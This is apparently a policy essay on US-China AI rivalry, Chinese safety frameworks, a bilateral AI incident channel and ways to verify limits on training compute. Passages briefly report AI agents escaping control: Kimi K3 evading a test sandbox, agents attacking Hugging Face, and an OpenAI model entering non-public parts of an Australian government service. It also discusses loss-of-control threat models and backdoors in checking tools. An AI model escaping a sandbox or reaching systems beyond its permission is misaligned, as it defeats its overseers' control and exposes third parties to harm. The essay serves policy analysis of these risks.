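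Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng has said since DeepSeek's early days that its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate how far Chinese research on self-improving AI has come, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it (Thorbecke).

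Chinese companies' goal of building AGI is not a national plan, but it may become one. American companies had pursued AGI for years before a US commission proposed a Manhattan Project to build it, and the Chinese government could take over its own companies' work if it saw AGI coming within reach.

Investment figures suggest that China was not making an all-out attempt, at least until recently. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state money, such as a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) set up in January 2025. Even with that whole fund added, the American total would be about six times the Chinese one. However, the field moves fast enough that these figures are already old, and low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips.

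The armed forces offer less reassurance. The Chinese military has formally aimed for "intelligentisation", the use of AI throughout warfare, since 2019, and Lee sees little sign in its published doctrine that anybody there favours restraint. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University researchers, examined 343 of the military's AI contracts from 2020 and found that it was buying things like autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software that predicts when equipment will break down. A military can race to acquire all of these without trying to build a superintelligence.

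Whether China is racing therefore depends on the kind of AI. Zhou's call for a Chinese Mythos is a clear case of racing out of fear. There is fairly strong evidence of a race in hacking and military AI, but only weak evidence that the state is racing to superintelligence. A race in hacking could still lead to a race to superintelligence, because better hacking agents are usually better at programming and AI research too.

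### Are Chinese models advanced enough to be dangerous?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies now debate. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from a faster pace.

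Xu is probably right that Chinese companies have seen fewer serious failures, but his advice does not follow. Chinese developers can learn from American failures without repeating them. They also have a reason to prepare now, because if the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind, they should match the models that attacked Hugging Face in July sometime between November 2026 and April 2027.

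The problem has also begun to appear in China, as Kimi K3 showed when it evaded a test sandbox. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025, warned a few months later that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). So some people with access to the leadership are worried, but Lee thinks those who study such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

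### What public texts leave out

Chinese frameworks and speeches also have foreign audiences. TC260 published version 3.0 in both Chinese and English, and a government that wants influence over global standards benefits from sounding responsible. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) thinks Beijing used earlier talks on AI safety mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats with no technical expertise.

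Propaganda alone does not explain the frameworks well, however. Much of the discussion is in Chinese and addressed to Chinese engineers, and TC260 has made its warnings more detailed each year. It is harder to tell how much weight these warnings carry when safety conflicts with growth or military power, because officials settle such disputes in private. A secret programme to build superintelligence would not appear in a public plan, but it would need enormous numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than a policy.

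Outsiders also know little about what Chinese companies find in their own tests. DeepSeek reportedly checks its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results.

### What Chinese developers have to do

Concern about loss of control has changed official advice much more than legal duties. Version 3.0 is not binding, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when inspecting companies, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). An official at the CAC's technology centre admitted that China still lacked routine expert testing of models' safety guardrails and for poisoned data and hidden backdoors. The plan is to combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

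The government imposes binding rules when it considers a danger urgent. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass security assessments that focus closely on political content. Regulators have also banned AI companions for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The dangers of agents, by contrast, were the subject of a 90-page research report by TC260, mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. China's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, also dealt with current harms (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*).

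A Chinese developer therefore has more to fear from a chatbot that insults the leadership than from an agent that might one day escape. Lee notes that such an insult can quickly put a company's future at risk. A broader AI law could change this, and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research on one.

Companies have taken some steps voluntarily. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the first to sign the safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and others later joined a Chinese pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in the autumn of 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Restricting cyberattacks mostly guards against misuse. In May Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier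 models it tests, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

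## Can rivals work together against loss of control?

An AI system that nobody controls threatens the state that built it as well as that state's rivals, so they share an interest in preventing loss of control. But each state also fears AI that its rival does control, which gives it a reason to cheat on any limit. Because neither can see what the other is doing, both may reject a joint slowdown even if they would prefer it to a race.

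This problem barely affects some kinds of cooperation. A country loses little by telling its rival how a model escaped its controls, or by warning that an agent is out of control, even if the rival ignores the information. Cheating on a cap on training is more tempting because a country gains the most from it when its rival complies.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained if Soviet weapons stayed under Soviet leaders' control, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

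### What can rivals safely share?

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than it helps you, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | What could go wrong | Difficulty |
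|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems; a rival hides a backdoor in the checking tool | Lower |
| Written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Little, if they record what both sides already know; a state may push standards that favour its own companies | Lower |
| Shared computers and software for safety research | A rival uses them to build more capable or harmful systems | Higher |
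| Joint tests of models | The tests reveal what a country knows about biological or nuclear weapons | Higher |

The ranking covers only the risks, because Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits. Joint tests might still be worth more than a shared definition.

They suggest developing checking tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see. A good AI checking tool would similarly confirm that a training run stayed under a limit and reveal nothing else about the model.

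Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated more with China than with any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes that Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Progress was slow even though this was about the easiest promise available, since hardly anyone wanted to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. Earlier that year, a meeting of officials and experts in Geneva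 had identified areas of risk but produced no significant results.

Trump and Xi's governments returned to the subject in 2026. On 20 September, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's commerce ministry described part of that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

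After the leaders' summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it artificial intelligence. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

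In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. These aims address both threat models, since a shared risk could come from a misaligned system and a misunderstanding could start a conflict between rivals.

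He did not mean that the race should slow down. In September he had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Trump wrote before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve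 humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is largely Bessent's own account, and it is unclear whether a small drone strike would count as a major action. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

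Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin that promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

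Each side also has a less cooperative reason to keep talking, since the talks are a chance to learn about its rival. Former American officials have defended them as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and Beijing has reportedly used earlier talks to study the United States. A government that expects to be studied will be reluctant to send the engineers who know the most.

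### What does the incident channel lack?

The governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what either side must do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

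To warn China about the attack on Hugging Face, American officials would first have had to hear about it from OpenAI and decide that a break-in at a private company was serious enough to report. Somebody in Beijing would then have had to receive the message, understand it and alert the operators of systems that the agents might attack next. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, so a warning through the channel might have arrived after the news. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees the lack of a role for private companies as a major gap.

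A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. Each country had to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to make every effort to render it harmless. An AI version could require a government to report an escaped agent within hours, list the servers and techniques it was using, stop it if possible and confirm when it had stopped.

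The duty to answer calls matters too. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI agent making several requests a second could do a great deal of damage while officials waited for a reply.

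Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries do not need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He suggests named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. These would help after a real accident, but they would do less against a government that ordered an attack and used the contacts to claim it was an accident.

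### How could anyone check a limit on training?

Because AI is harder to count than missiles, most proposals limit the computing power used to train a model. Researchers measure this by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4.

The size of the limit makes a large difference to how easily others can check it. Proposals often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training takes roughly this long:

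| Operations | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A country would need to run an enormous data centre for months to break a limit of 10^27, which would give others time to notice. Any large data centre could break a limit of 10^24 in a few days or less, so inspectors would have to watch every such data centre continuously. Newer chips are several times faster than the H100 and would shorten these times.

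Inspectors could count new chips at factories in Taiwan and elsewhere and track them to their owners. But they would miss chips that smugglers had already moved, and they would need access to China's own chip factories. Chips could also report their location or how much computing they had done. Bucknall and colleagues write that this technology is at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering, perhaps with spot checks on shipments as a backup. China would also have to trust that American chips' reports were accurate. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

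Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips would use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and satellites can spot its buildings and cooling equipment. But satellites can't tell whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A state could also split the training between smaller sites, though this would slow the training down.

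Inspectors would therefore need to check what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, while the developer keeps a log of the whole run. Inspectors would rerun a few segments of the training and check whether each one produced the next snapshot. A false log would be difficult to pass off because the rerun results would not match the snapshots. This works only at sites the inspectors know about, and the inspected country may fear that they will also learn about its security systems.

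Whistleblowers can reveal a secret site, but it may take a long time. A large project needs many engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Israel's nuclear weapons programme had been running for decades when Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave details and photographs to a British newspaper in 1986, for which he spent 18 years in prison. A government can reduce leaks by punishing them harshly, or by using AI agents for most of the research so that fewer people are able to leak.

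Several imperfect checks can still be effective together. If each of these four had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent (1 − 0.6^4). The true figure is lower because the checks are not fully independent: a state that hides its chips carefully will also choose its staff carefully.

In the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify agreements covering projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They described six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, but found that much of the technology still needed development. Governments could start developing it together before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured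 nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit such joint work with helping arms control.

### Three proposed agreements

The proposals differ over how much AI development to stop, and when:

| Proposal | What it limits | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two MIRI colleagues, 2025) | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that could lead to superintelligence | Other members impose penalties and may finally disable the project by sabotage or force |
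| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) | Training above 10^27 operations, and systems that run above 10^20 operations a second | Chips stop working if they do not receive regular permission |
| *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill) | Nothing until AI reaches an agreed threshold; then a brief pause while countries negotiate | The countries decide during the negotiations |

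MIRI's draft is the strictest. It would ban new training runs starting at a twentieth of GPT-4's scale and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, far smaller than the clusters of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues considered. The training limit is low because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. By one Epoch AI estimate, the amount needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. The draft therefore restricts research as well, which is harder to check than chips because ideas are easier to hide.

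Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher, which makes it much easier to monitor, but dangerous models may increasingly fall below it. His enforcement method has the advantage of not requiring bombing. But whoever grants the permission can switch off another country's AI, so Washington and Beijing would have to share that power or give it to someone they both trusted. Chips made before the agreement, or in secret, would keep working without permission.

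MacAskill's convention requires the least now, which makes it the easiest to accept. But like Aschenbrenner's plan, it relies on the leading country to stop late in the race, and governments could not build a chip monitoring system during a brief pause. The convention would work much better if they built one beforehand.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Governments tried to control a decisive technology once before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were in place.

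Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

An AI agreement would face similar disputes. The leading country will want inspections before it gives up anything. Its rival will see foreign inspectors as spies and a freeze as a way to keep it behind, which is how China already sees American chip controls. MIRI's draft would let countries keep the models they have, so the United States would still have the better ones.

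The Baruch Plan's failure does not prove that every such offer must fail. Stalin already had a crash programme to build the bomb and spies inside the American one, and may never have intended to accept. The Soviet Union also had little reason to fear that its own bombs would act by themselves. A country that is behind in AI has more to gain from an agreement, because its own systems could escape its control. But this makes agreement more likely only if its leaders take that danger seriously.

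Later arms control succeeded mostly where each side could check the other. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and underwater, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. A 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, rather than the warheads inside the missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed the same year, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme for years after joining.

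Rival states can find and count large AI data centres, much as they can missile launchers. AI research is harder to monitor because, as in biology, the same laboratory can do harmless or dangerous work. The first binding limits would therefore have the best chance of succeeding if they applied to large concentrations of chips. Such limits could slow the most expensive projects but would not stop researchers from finding cheaper methods.

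### How do other countries see it?

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, so both threats reach them from abroad. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Nothing the United States and China have announced about their incident channel would require anyone to warn Australia of such an incident.

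Nuclear power offers a model for a wider duty to report accidents. In April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A similar rule for escaped AI agents would place little burden on the leading states and would not require limits on training.

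For many of these countries, rival-state AI includes the AI they buy. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026, foreign customers saw that they could lose access through a decision they had no part in. Chinese open-weight models are harder to take away but offer less protection against misuse. Governments also have different priorities. Close American allies tend to share the US government's fear of China, while the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is mostly about using AI for development. A country with little computing power may worry more about being left out than about anyone losing control.

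Xi has called for shared international rules, which Trump opposes. China's position appeals to governments that want a say in the rules, but they cannot yet tell whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

Some countries have more influence over AI through the chip supply chain than through their own AI companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries form a coalition and use trade penalties to deter anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. This would be difficult because many of them depend on the United States for their defence. So far, the Netherlands has limited exports of ASML's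 machines to China largely under American pressure, which helps the United States in its race with China.

Small countries could supply inspectors whom both rivals might accept. Swiss and Swedish officers have helped monitor the Korean armistice since 1953. They can also start negotiations that large countries later join. In 1958 Ireland proposed an agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed ten years later. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so a country considering giving up frontier AI has good reason to ask for its share of the benefits at the start.
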